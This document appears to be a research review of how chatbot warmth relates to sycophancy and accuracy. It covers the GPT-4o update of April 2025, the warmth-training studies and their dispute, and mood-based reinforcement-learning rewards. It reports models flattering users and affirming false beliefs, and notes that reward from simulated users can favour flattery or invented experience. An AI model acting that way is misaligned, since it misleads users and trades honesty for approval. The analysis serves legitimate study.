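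Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings of helpfulness have a blind spot. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that people are indifferent to endorsement. The friend's replies contained more endorsement but also less reframing, so their effects on the ratings could have cancelled out. Endorsement also isn't always harmful, since someone cheated by a landlord may benefit from hearing that it was wrong. The study did not follow people to see whether they became angrier or calmer.

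In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice to rank several replies to the same post twice. They ranked the replies first by what the poster would want now, and then by what would help the poster make progress, even if it was less comforting.

In the preregistered study, 178 raters gave nearly the same rankings for expected immediate preference as for expected longer-term help. The study compared the tuned model OLMo 3 7B Instruct with three versions that the researchers had trained to imitate popular Reddit replies. The imitations, which were often harsh or cynical, beat the original in 23–25% of rankings for immediate preference and 25–26% for longer-term help.

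A gap between immediate preference and expected longer-term help appeared only in a second, exploratory study with 159 raters. One model in that study was trained first to match its approach to the situation, then to improve the quality of its advice. Raters ranked it above the original model 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). A developer who collected only immediate preferences would have seen no reason to choose the new model. However, raters also thought its replies were slightly more likely to do harm. They were predicting what would help a stranger, and nobody measured whether the replies did help.

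To test how tuning changes advice, Kumar and colleagues had an LLM judge classify replies from successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. The share of replies that both comforted the person and respected their ability to choose for themselves was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final version. For three leading commercial models, tested on a slightly different set of posts, the share was between 91% and almost 100%, compared with 46.2% for top-rated human replies. At least for personal advice, tuning seems to make models more reassuring, which we would not expect if it simply favoured information over sympathy.

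But a model that reassures nearly everybody is not attuned to what each situation calls for. The versions of OLMo, including the base model, agreed with the human replies about which approach to take only slightly more often than chance, with kappas of about 0.07. The base model already lacked a good sense of when to comfort and when to challenge, and tuning mainly shifted its poorly matched mix of replies toward comfort.

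The tuned model has some of the information it needs for a better match. A probe of its internal activity before it replied picked the fitting approach (support, challenge or practical help) with 65.4% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for its replies. When challenge was called for, the probe detected this in 75% of cases, but the model challenged people constructively in only 5%. This resembles the earlier gap between inferring what somebody knows and using the inference. The model may have inferred little, though, because a probe given only the numerical representations of the post's words reached 59.9% accuracy.

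### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI agreed that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and had begun to restore the previous version the next day.

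The update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how a second reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives 1.0 to reply B, which asks the driver what happened, and 0.4 to reply C, which blames the examiner. The thumbs reward gives B 0.2 and C 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, B scores 0.84 and C scores 0.50. If it counts for 50%, B scores 0.60 and C scores 0.65, so training favours the flattering reply even though the individual rewards for each reply are the same as before.

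Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have an advantage over the ratings used for InstructGPT because they come from the person who asked. But people usually click right after reading. At that point, a driver who has been told that the examiner was unfair knows how pleasant that was to hear, but not yet whether believing it will help with the next test.

OpenAI's checks before the release shared this weakness. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model. Afterwards, the company said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

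### GPT-5 and the return of warmth

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it described the model as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own targeted tests, sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and many users found it cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. On 15 August it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

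Phrases like these are warm but not attuned, because they could come before an answer to almost anything. OpenAI then gave users more control over ChatGPT's tone. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was warmer by default and offered more preset personalities, including friendly and efficient ones. In December, OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Settings are a reasonable way for one chatbot to serve people with different tastes, but they help less when one person's needs change, as with a driver who wants sympathy on the evening of the test and tips two days later.

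The complaints prompted a blind comparison of the two models. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked 161 people, most of them in jobs such as teaching, coaching or human resources, to judge replies to posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post came with one reply from GPT-4o, one from GPT-5 and two popular human comments. Raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on nearly every quality, including effectiveness and support, but found GPT-5 a little less focused on pleasing people. The two models ranked about equally overall. GPT-4o ranked slightly higher when raters judged which advice would do the most good over several months, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results give little support to the idea that people missed GPT-4o only because it flattered them.

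*HEART* found the reverse order, with GPT-5 ranked first and GPT-4o just below the human replies. The ratings imply that GPT-5's reply would beat GPT-4o's about 66% of the time. GPT-5 also did better on the dimension that covers acknowledging and validating feelings. The instructions may explain the reversal, since *HEART* told every model to act as a supportive listener, keep its reply short and acknowledge feelings. Huang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 rushed to give advice by default but held back when told to. This evidence suggests that the people who called GPT-5 cold were complaining about its default manner rather than a lost ability.

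A survey in *When AI Gives Advice* suggests why no single default will please everybody. The researchers asked 148 students which of three chatbots they would want for a personal problem: a warm friend, a structured coach or an ordinary commercial chatbot. Many preferred the friend or the ordinary chatbot to the coach. Those who trusted AI more tended to prefer the friend, while those who trusted it less tended to prefer the ordinary chatbot. Students valued listening and validation in both the friend and the coach, but expected goal-focused guidance mainly from the coach.

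Within seven months, OpenAI's chatbot became too flattering for many users, then too cold, and then warmer again. Whether preference training makes a chatbot drier or kinder therefore depends on what the developer rewards. We can't tell from these episodes how strong any of these pressures was. The April update changed several things at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of memory or newer data. The company's A/B tests had a comparison group, but they measured whether people liked the model, and sycophantic models tend to do well on that measure. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its manner, and the users who protested were not a random sample. Some may have missed the warmth, while others may have missed a familiar tool that had suddenly disappeared.

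## Training models to be warmer, and the dispute over what it costs

If warmth and accuracy compete, making a chatbot warmer should make it less accurate. OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 warmer, but it relied on internal tests. Researchers at Oxford trained five models to be warmer and found that all five made more mistakes. In October 2026, another group trained models on the same kind of conversations without making the replies warmer, and most of those models' scores also fell.

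### Five models trained on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of conversation, including factual questions, technical problems, requests for advice and refusals, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to make each reply sound warmer while keeping its meaning, content and accuracy the same, and checked 50 of the new replies against the originals.

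They then used SFT to train five chatbots on the warmer replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Their automatic warmth score measures how much better a text fits after openings such as "My friend said" than after openings such as "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also judged that the trained models sounded warmer.

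The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models answered in their own words, and an LLM judge compared their answers with the correct ones. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise, estimated by regression, was 7.4 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the relative rise averaged about 60%.

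The paper's abstract gives a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 points, and in the university's announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate. The average rise was below 9 points on every test, so rises of 10 to 30 points can only have occurred for particular models and kinds of question.

An Oxford Internet Institute project page (2026) with the same title as the paper gives an example of such an error. Most models will say the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax. A warmer model might instead call coughing "an interesting response" and treat the claim as fascinating.

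### When the user is sad or mistaken

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some described the user's relationship with the chatbot, and some said how much depended on the answer. In other versions, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

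| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models got significantly worse when users were sad, but anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The effect of sadness matters because sad users are the ones developers of companion chatbots most want to comfort.

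The paper also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. Part of this increase comes from the general rise in errors, since a warm model would get more questions wrong even if it ignored what the user believed. The gap in error rates was about 7 percentage points on plain questions, and the false belief itself added roughly 4 more.

### Training the same models to be cold

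Any further training can make a model worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was the cause. For their most important control, they trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions.

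The researchers used identical settings for warm and cold training on the two open models. On GPT-4o, cold training was less stable, so they had to lower its learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the model) from 0.25 to 0.1 times OpenAI's default. This weakens the GPT-4o comparison. They also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

Three other checks ruled out simpler explanations. Warm models gave shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length lowered the average rise in errors only to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. They did about as well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the warm models therefore kept the knowledge and reasoning these tests require.

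Finally, the researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt telling them to be caring and friendly, instead of training them to be warmer. This had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The largest drops in accuracy, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, occurred when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues see OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as a sign that the trade-off already affects real products. But they note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that few real messages may combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question.

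### The same source with the tone unchanged

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study lacked a more basic control, a model trained on the unmodified replies. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests mostly consist of single questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, whatever the tone, and this control would measure that effect.

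They rebuilt the dataset from the same source with 15,870 conversations, almost ten times the original size, and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. In the second, they made every reply warm, using the instructions from the Oxford study. In the third, called adaptive, they varied the tone with the situation: direct for facts and code, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine and other serious matters, and warm for emotional messages. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on every version and tested them on 11 datasets.

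The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points, except for CounselBench, where a judge rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5:

| Test | Llama 3.1, unchanged | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, unchanged | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, unchanged | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
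| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| CounselBench | −0.22 | +0.81 | −0.91 | +0.05 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

Both studies used the first three tests, though in different formats. On these tests, the warm models lost an average of 5.9 points, close to the 7.4 that Ibrahim and colleagues found, while the models trained on unchanged replies lost 6.3. Across the nine comparisons behind these averages, the warm model did worse than the other model in four, better in four, and the same in one. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how much accuracy falls after warm training, but disagree about whether the warmth causes it.

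The clearest sign that warm training does extra harm is on TriviaQA, where it lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by 4 points more than training on unchanged replies did. But with 500 questions, the standard error of such a difference can be about 3 points. Shi and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording, so a chatty answer may be marked wrong even when it is right.

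The large losses on GSM8K also need cautious interpretation, because the prompt told models to return only a number. Llama solved 39% of the problems before any training. Adding a warm system prompt raised this to 65%, probably because the prompt's detailed instructions incidentally helped the model organise its reasoning. The score may therefore depend as much on whether a model works through the problem as on its mathematical ability. Training on ordinary conversations could also have weakened DeepSeek-R1's tendency to reason before answering. Ibrahim and colleagues, who asked their models to work step by step, found almost no change on GSM8K.

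### Training that matches the tests

If a mismatch between training and tests causes the losses, better-matched data should prevent them. Shi and colleagues put together 4,803 examples from sources close to their tests, including training questions from GSM8K and MedQA and conversations about mental health. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout, and the other was adaptive, with a warm tone only for the 17% of prompts that asked for emotional support.

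On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm models lost an average of 0.6 points and the adaptive ones lost 1.9. A model can therefore learn to be warm on every subject and lose almost no factual accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warmth brings a fixed loss of accuracy.

Whether the matching made the difference is less clear. The dataset was less than a third the size of the rebuilt ShareGPT set, and the models went through it only once, so they had less training and less opportunity to forget. Practice on MedQA questions might also have hidden a drop in MedQA scores caused by warmth. The experiment didn't include a comparison model trained on data with an unchanged tone.

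Some results count against training models to be uniformly warm. The MASK test pressures a model to contradict what it believes, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. After uniformly warm training on the matched data, honesty on this test fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. After adaptive training, it fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen. The two training sets used the same prompts, so the difference must come from the replies. But the adaptive set included firm corrections of mistaken users, so the models may have benefited from practice in disagreeing rather than from less warmth.

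After training for adaptive tone, Llama's score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32%. Adaptive training on ShareGPT lowered CounselBench scores for all three models. On the matched data, it raised Llama's score by 0.10 and DeepSeek's by 0.03 but lowered Qwen's by 0.26. Shi and colleagues also used six other measures of empathy, on which uniform warmth scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. Adaptive tone raised all six scores for Llama but only one for Qwen. In a single run of reinforcement learning for empathy, Qwen2.5 7B's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on TriviaQA and its honesty on MASK each fell by about 6 points.

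The six measures matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathic in 70–80% of cases. The automatic warmth score from the Oxford study matched them in only 31%, worse than guessing. It usually rated a short neutral reply above an empathic one, and did no better than chance when the replies had similar lengths. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people judge their models' warmth, so this doesn't undermine the claim that the models sounded warmer, though a model can sound warmer without being more empathic.

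### EmoFact and questions from upset users

Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion in the Oxford study. Shi and colleagues examined emotions with their own test, EmoFact, which adds emotional sentences to tasks that a model can get right or wrong. They took 1,664 items from ten of their datasets and wrote sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation. Each variant of an item has one of these sentences before or after the question, which makes eight variants per item and 13,312 in total. One variant of a mathematics problem about typing speed ends with the user saying they feel lost in a dark void.

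They ran EmoFact on Llama and DeepSeek, in their original form and after each of the two kinds of matched training. Adding an emotional sentence raised honesty scores on MASK in all six models, by 5 to 24 points. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. TriviaQA scores did not improve in any model and fell by as much as 5 points.

The position of the sentence mattered a great deal. These are the results for the original Llama:

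| Test | No emotion | Emotion before the question | Emotion after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning, correct | 43% | 42% | 17% |
| MASK, honest | 36% | 35% | 60% |

Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion may put a model into a more careful mode, in which it prioritizes honest help over agreement. A simpler explanation would cover both rows of the table: if a user's message ends with a cry for help, the model may respond to that and neglect the request, so it gets the medical question wrong and doesn't write the dishonest article. Shi and colleagues did find that Llama sometimes answered emotional medical questions by referring the user to crisis services, much as Anthropic's early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. A desperate person who asks a medical question usually needs an answer as well as acknowledgement, so neglecting the question is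 a failure of attunement as well as accuracy.

After matched training, an emotional sentence lowered Llama's medical reasoning score by 4 points with either tone, compared with 14 points before training.

EmoFact gives only weak evidence about whether warmth makes models worse with upset users. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA combined, emotion widened the gap between the warm and original versions of Llama by about 2 points and left DeepSeek's unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that emotions in general widened the gap by 1.4 points, so the results are compatible. EmoFact did not add false beliefs to factual questions or include the models trained on unchanged ShareGPT replies.

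### Why the two controls seem to conflict

Cold training on ShareGPT did little or no harm, which suggests that the conversations themselves are harmless. Training on the unchanged replies did about as much harm as warm training, which suggests that they aren't. The details of the two controls differ in several ways:

| | Cold control | Unchanged-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
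| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Replies | Rewritten to be direct and concise | ChatGPT's originals |
| Learning rate for open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Factual answers | Free text, marked by an LLM judge | Multiple choice or exact match |

One possible explanation is that the cold style improved accuracy and so hid the damage from training. Suppose that training on these conversations adds *d* points of error whatever the tone, that a warm style adds *w*, and that a cold style adds *c*. Roughly, the Oxford results then say that

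d + w = 7.4 and d + c = 0

This determines the difference between warm and cold (w − c = 7.4) but not d. If training is harmless, d = 0 and warmth accounts for the full 7.4 points. But the equations also hold if d = 6, w = 1.4 and c = −6, in which case training does most of the harm and a concise style offsets it. The results from Shi and colleagues give d = 6.3 and d + w = 5.9, so w is about −0.4.

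Cold training reduced errors for Llama 70B, so a concise style may well help. But the cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o scored close to the originals. If the training harmed these models and the concise style made up for it, the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly in both, which would be quite a coincidence.

Differences in model size and amount of training are a more natural explanation. The Oxford study trained its warm models on 1,617 conversations, twice each, while Shi and colleagues trained theirs on almost five times as many in total, at twice the learning rate. Small models may also forget more easily. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, was also the only warm model in the Oxford study to lose much on MMLU, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. So *d* could be close to zero for large, lightly trained models and considerable for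 small, heavily trained ones.

That still wouldn't explain why warmth lowered the large models' scores by several points but not the small models' scores. The test format may partly explain the difference, since a warm model that writes freely can avoid saying that coughing won't stop a heart attack, but it can't hedge when it has to choose between two options. The losses from rough training and from warmth may also overlap, because warmth can't lower a model's score on questions it already gets wrong after rough training.

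Shi and colleagues' experiments with prompts show that warmth can lower accuracy even without training, when forgetting cannot be the cause. The warm system prompt lowered Llama's score from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, but by only 1 to 2 points on the other two tests. A different prompt, which put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate, raised Llama's score to 80% on TruthfulQA and 59% on MedQA. Llama's CounselBench score also rose, from 3.47 to 3.78. A few sentences of instruction can therefore prevent the loss of accuracy that warmth causes in some models.

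The unchanged-tone control provides little evidence about false beliefs, which produced some of the largest effects in the Oxford study. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions of opinion, and their three models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before training, so their sycophancy could hardly increase. Accuracy and resistance to pressure may also be partly separate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity in a "truthful" direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from changing them when a user objected. Pushing in a different direction prevented many of those changes and barely affected accuracy. A model might therefore lose general knowledge through forgetting and, separately, become more deferential through warmth.

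Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used the same technique on warmth in Llama 2 7B Chat. Adding warmth left sycophancy at about 85%, though that was already near its ceiling. Reducing sycophancy to 46% also cut warmth from 62% to 27%. When they mathematically separated the directions for the two traits and raised warmth while reducing sycophancy, sycophancy was about 52% and warmth was 43%. The two traits overlap only partly inside this model.

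One experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the same conversations with five sets of replies: the originals, a neutral paraphrase, a warm version, a cold version, and each model's own replies. The paraphrase would show whether rewriting alone changes anything, and training on a model's own replies should cause very little forgetting. Researchers would do a short and a long training run for each version, repeat each several times, and then give the models free-text and multiple-choice tests, with and without users expressing sadness and false beliefs. If warm replies caused more errors than the neutral paraphrase, warmth would be the cause. If the two did equally badly and the models' own replies did no harm, the cause would be the training data.

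### Added warmth and ordinary helpfulness training

Both groups started with tuned models and made them warmer. The suspicion about helpfulness training concerns an earlier stage, when models may become more informative but less attuned. Even if adding warmth at the end makes models less accurate, that doesn't show that the earlier training made them less warm. Tuning could have made a model both kinder and more accurate before gains in one began to reduce the other.

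The unchanged-tone models provide more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues trained them on ordinary ChatGPT replies, and all three models' CounselBench scores fell, by 0.22 to 0.91 points. This somewhat supports the suspicion, since imitating ordinary helpful replies made the models sound less empathic. But most of their accuracy scores fell too, so the loss of empathy didn't come with better information. The replies also came from an early version of ChatGPT and may have been less warm than what these newer models wrote by default. And Llama got its starting score under a prompt that told it not to add emotional language, so the test may be weak evidence of how it normally responds.

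Evidence from base models points the other way. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. One of their measures, social sycophancy, combines emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's framing. Another is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects:

| Model | Social sycophancy: base → SFT → final | Abandons correct answers: base → SFT → final |
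|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% → 77% → 75% | 66% → 53% → 43% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% → 84% → 87% | 78% → 61% → 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% → 75% → 74% | 59% → 51% → 46% |

Ordinary SFT, with no warm rewriting, made the models more accommodating in personal conversations but less likely to give in on facts. If warmth and accuracy always competed, both tendencies should have increased. The size of the social increase is uncertain because the social score mixes validation with other habits, and Yang and colleagues could score the base models only on their coherent replies. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that helpfulness training removes expressions of sympathy, and it fits the earlier finding that OLMo 3 comforted people far more often after tuning than before.

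None of these measures captures attunement. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o made every reply warmer, including answers to technical questions from people who had expressed no feelings. A model trained on such data will probably respond to the driver's "What should I practise before Thursday?" with much the same sympathy as "I feel so stupid." The study therefore estimates the harm from indiscriminate warmth, which may be greater than the harm from warmth that fits the person. Adaptive tone is closer to attunement, but Shi and colleagues assigned the tone in their matched data by source, so every mathematics problem got a direct answer even if the student was upset.

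The conversations used in warmth training may also matter. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect of warmth training on safety varied between models, and that it was less harmful when the warm replies answered disagreeable users. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose protecting accuracy by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. A model trained that way might tell the driver that failing again is miserable and that nothing in their message suggests the examiner was unfair.

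## Training methods that reward social and task success together

Training on warmer replies changes how a chatbot sounds, while newer methods reward what its replies achieve, such as whether a distressed person feels better after a conversation or a customer gets the right hotel room without losing patience. The reported gains are often very large, but language models simulate most of the users and judge most of the conversations, so the results depend heavily on which models the researchers chose.

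### Rewarding the user's mood at the end of the conversation

When a reward model scores one reply at a time, a question earns no credit for the answer it brings out. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, reward a chatbot for the whole conversation instead. They borrow a simulated user from an existing test, the Sentient Benchmark, and keep a running score of that user's mood from 0 to 100. Training works like this:

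1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. It then writes to the chatbot as that person.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make the person feel, updates the mood score and writes the person's next message to match.
4. The exchange continues until the person reaches the emotional goal, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed.
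5. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward, and the training algorithm makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more probable.

Suppose the driver who failed again starts with a score of 40. If the chatbot gives five tips, the score falls to 25 and the driver leaves, so the reward is 0.25. If it instead asks what happened, the score rises to 50 and the driver mentions stalling at roundabouts. A single tip about clutch control then raises the score to 80, for a reward of 0.8, and the question now gets credit for the advice it made possible.

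Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from the simulator's written reasoning. This is a much weaker sense of the word than in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Anyone can check that the score fits the reasoning, but not that a real driver would have felt the same way.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios, with either PPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before each reply:

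| Version | Emotional support | Everyday chat | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

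Mathematics scores fell slightly in every version and programming scores rose, so the training doesn't seem to have reduced general ability much. In emotional support, the best version came close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. In everyday chat it was 21 points behind Gemini, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the training scenarios.

DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test. When the researchers made these users harder to please and less open about their feelings, the best version's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on the difficult users from the start scored only 44.7 on the difficult test, perhaps because too few of its conversations went well enough to learn from. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the mood score correlates with an established relationship questionnaire, but no real users took part in the training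 or in these tests.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. Reply C, which blames the examiner, gets a reward of 0.9 if it raises the simulated driver's mood to 90. The hidden intention offers some protection, because flattery may not please a user who secretly wants an honest assessment. But praise and "deep empathy" became more common during training, as measured by an LLM judge, and the "deep empathy" category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself. Some of the increase could therefore be sycophancy or invented experience.

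All the trained versions moved from a solution-oriented style to an empathic one. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, and it probably is for the driver who feels stupid, but it would make the reply worse for the driver who asks what to practise before Thursday. Some evidence suggests that the timing of advice also improved. In the best version, advice stayed rare, but its average effect on the user's mood went from clearly negative to positive.

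### Changing the priorities from turn to turn

The final mood shows that a conversation went well without showing which replies helped. MICA (2026), another method for emotional support, addresses this by working out how much credit each turn deserves. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, change the standard for judging each turn. Their method, CARE, has a small language model read the conversation so far and write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the next reply. The criteria cover understanding the person's situation, validating their feelings and helping them to act. A second model scores each candidate reply against them, and the reward is

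reward = w₁ × understanding + w₂ × validation + w₃ × help to act

Each term uses the average score on the criteria of that kind, and the three weights add up to 1. Each message has its own rubric, which applies to all candidate replies to that message.

In one published case, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The weights were 0.30 for understanding, 0.25 for validation and 0.45 for help. The reply scored 4 and 3 on the criteria for understanding, 3 and 2 for validation, and 4 and 3 for help, so its total was

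0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 3.5 = 3.25 out of 5

In another case, a parent took a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the weights for validation and help were the reverse of those for the leaking pipe. Suppose reply A, the five tips, scores 3 for understanding, 1 for validation and 5 for help, while reply B, the acknowledgement and question, scores 3, 5 and 1. B wins by 3.4 to 2.6 with the parent's weights, and A wins by the same margin with those for the leaking pipe. A reward like this can therefore avoid the averaging problem, in which one fixed balance has to serve people with different needs.

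Validation still determined a quarter of the reward for the plumbing reply, and no weight in the three published cases was below 0.25. A chatbot trained this way could easily learn to add some sympathy to every practical answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained the rubric writer on 1,500 examples based on existing support conversations. They then trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, rewarding rubrics that gave the preferred reply a higher score. The resulting rubrics provided a useful but not strong signal of which reply people preferred. On 166 new pairs, they scored the chosen reply higher in 59% of cases and the other reply higher in 29%, with ties in the rest.

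After this training, validation had the highest average weight early in a conversation, and understanding overtook it at around the eighth turn. The weight on help to act stayed low throughout. Since the chatbot's training conversations lasted eight turns, validation probably had the highest weight for nearly all of its training.

### CARE under different judges

Huang and colleagues compared methods on the Sentient Benchmark, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model each time. They ran MICA themselves, and the CARE row shows the version that used RLVER's training procedure with the new reward. The table gives average scores, with the share of successful conversations in brackets:

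| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.1 (3%) | 7.6 (2%) | 31.9 (0%) |
| RLVER | 46.5 (22%) | 53.1 (24%) | 65.0 (0%) |
| MICA | 79.0 (56%) | 83.5 (68%) | 82.5 (6%) |
| CARE | 91.4 (72%) | 98.9 (88%) | 96.5 (30%) |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but they disagree widely about how often CARE succeeds. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, most conversations seem to have ended near the top of the scale without meeting the condition for success. RLVER's score of 46.5 is far below the 79.2 in its own paper, where DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing.

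The largest gains came on EMPA, a test of support over whole conversations. CARE beat MICA there by 44, 55 or 13 points, depending on the judge. But CARE took its three kinds of empathy from EMPA, so the reward and the test have a lot in common. On EQ-Bench 3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts, CARE led by only 3 to 8 points. The improvement over the untrained model on that test was also smaller for larger models, falling from 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B to 2.9 for Qwen3-32B.

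CARE scored lower than MICA on EQ-Bench 3's measure of warmth with every judge. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, it also scored below the untrained model (7.8 compared with 9.7). But CARE scored higher than MICA and the untrained model on insight and practical emotional support. Its higher totals therefore didn't come only from sounding kinder, which fits the distinction between warmth and attunement.

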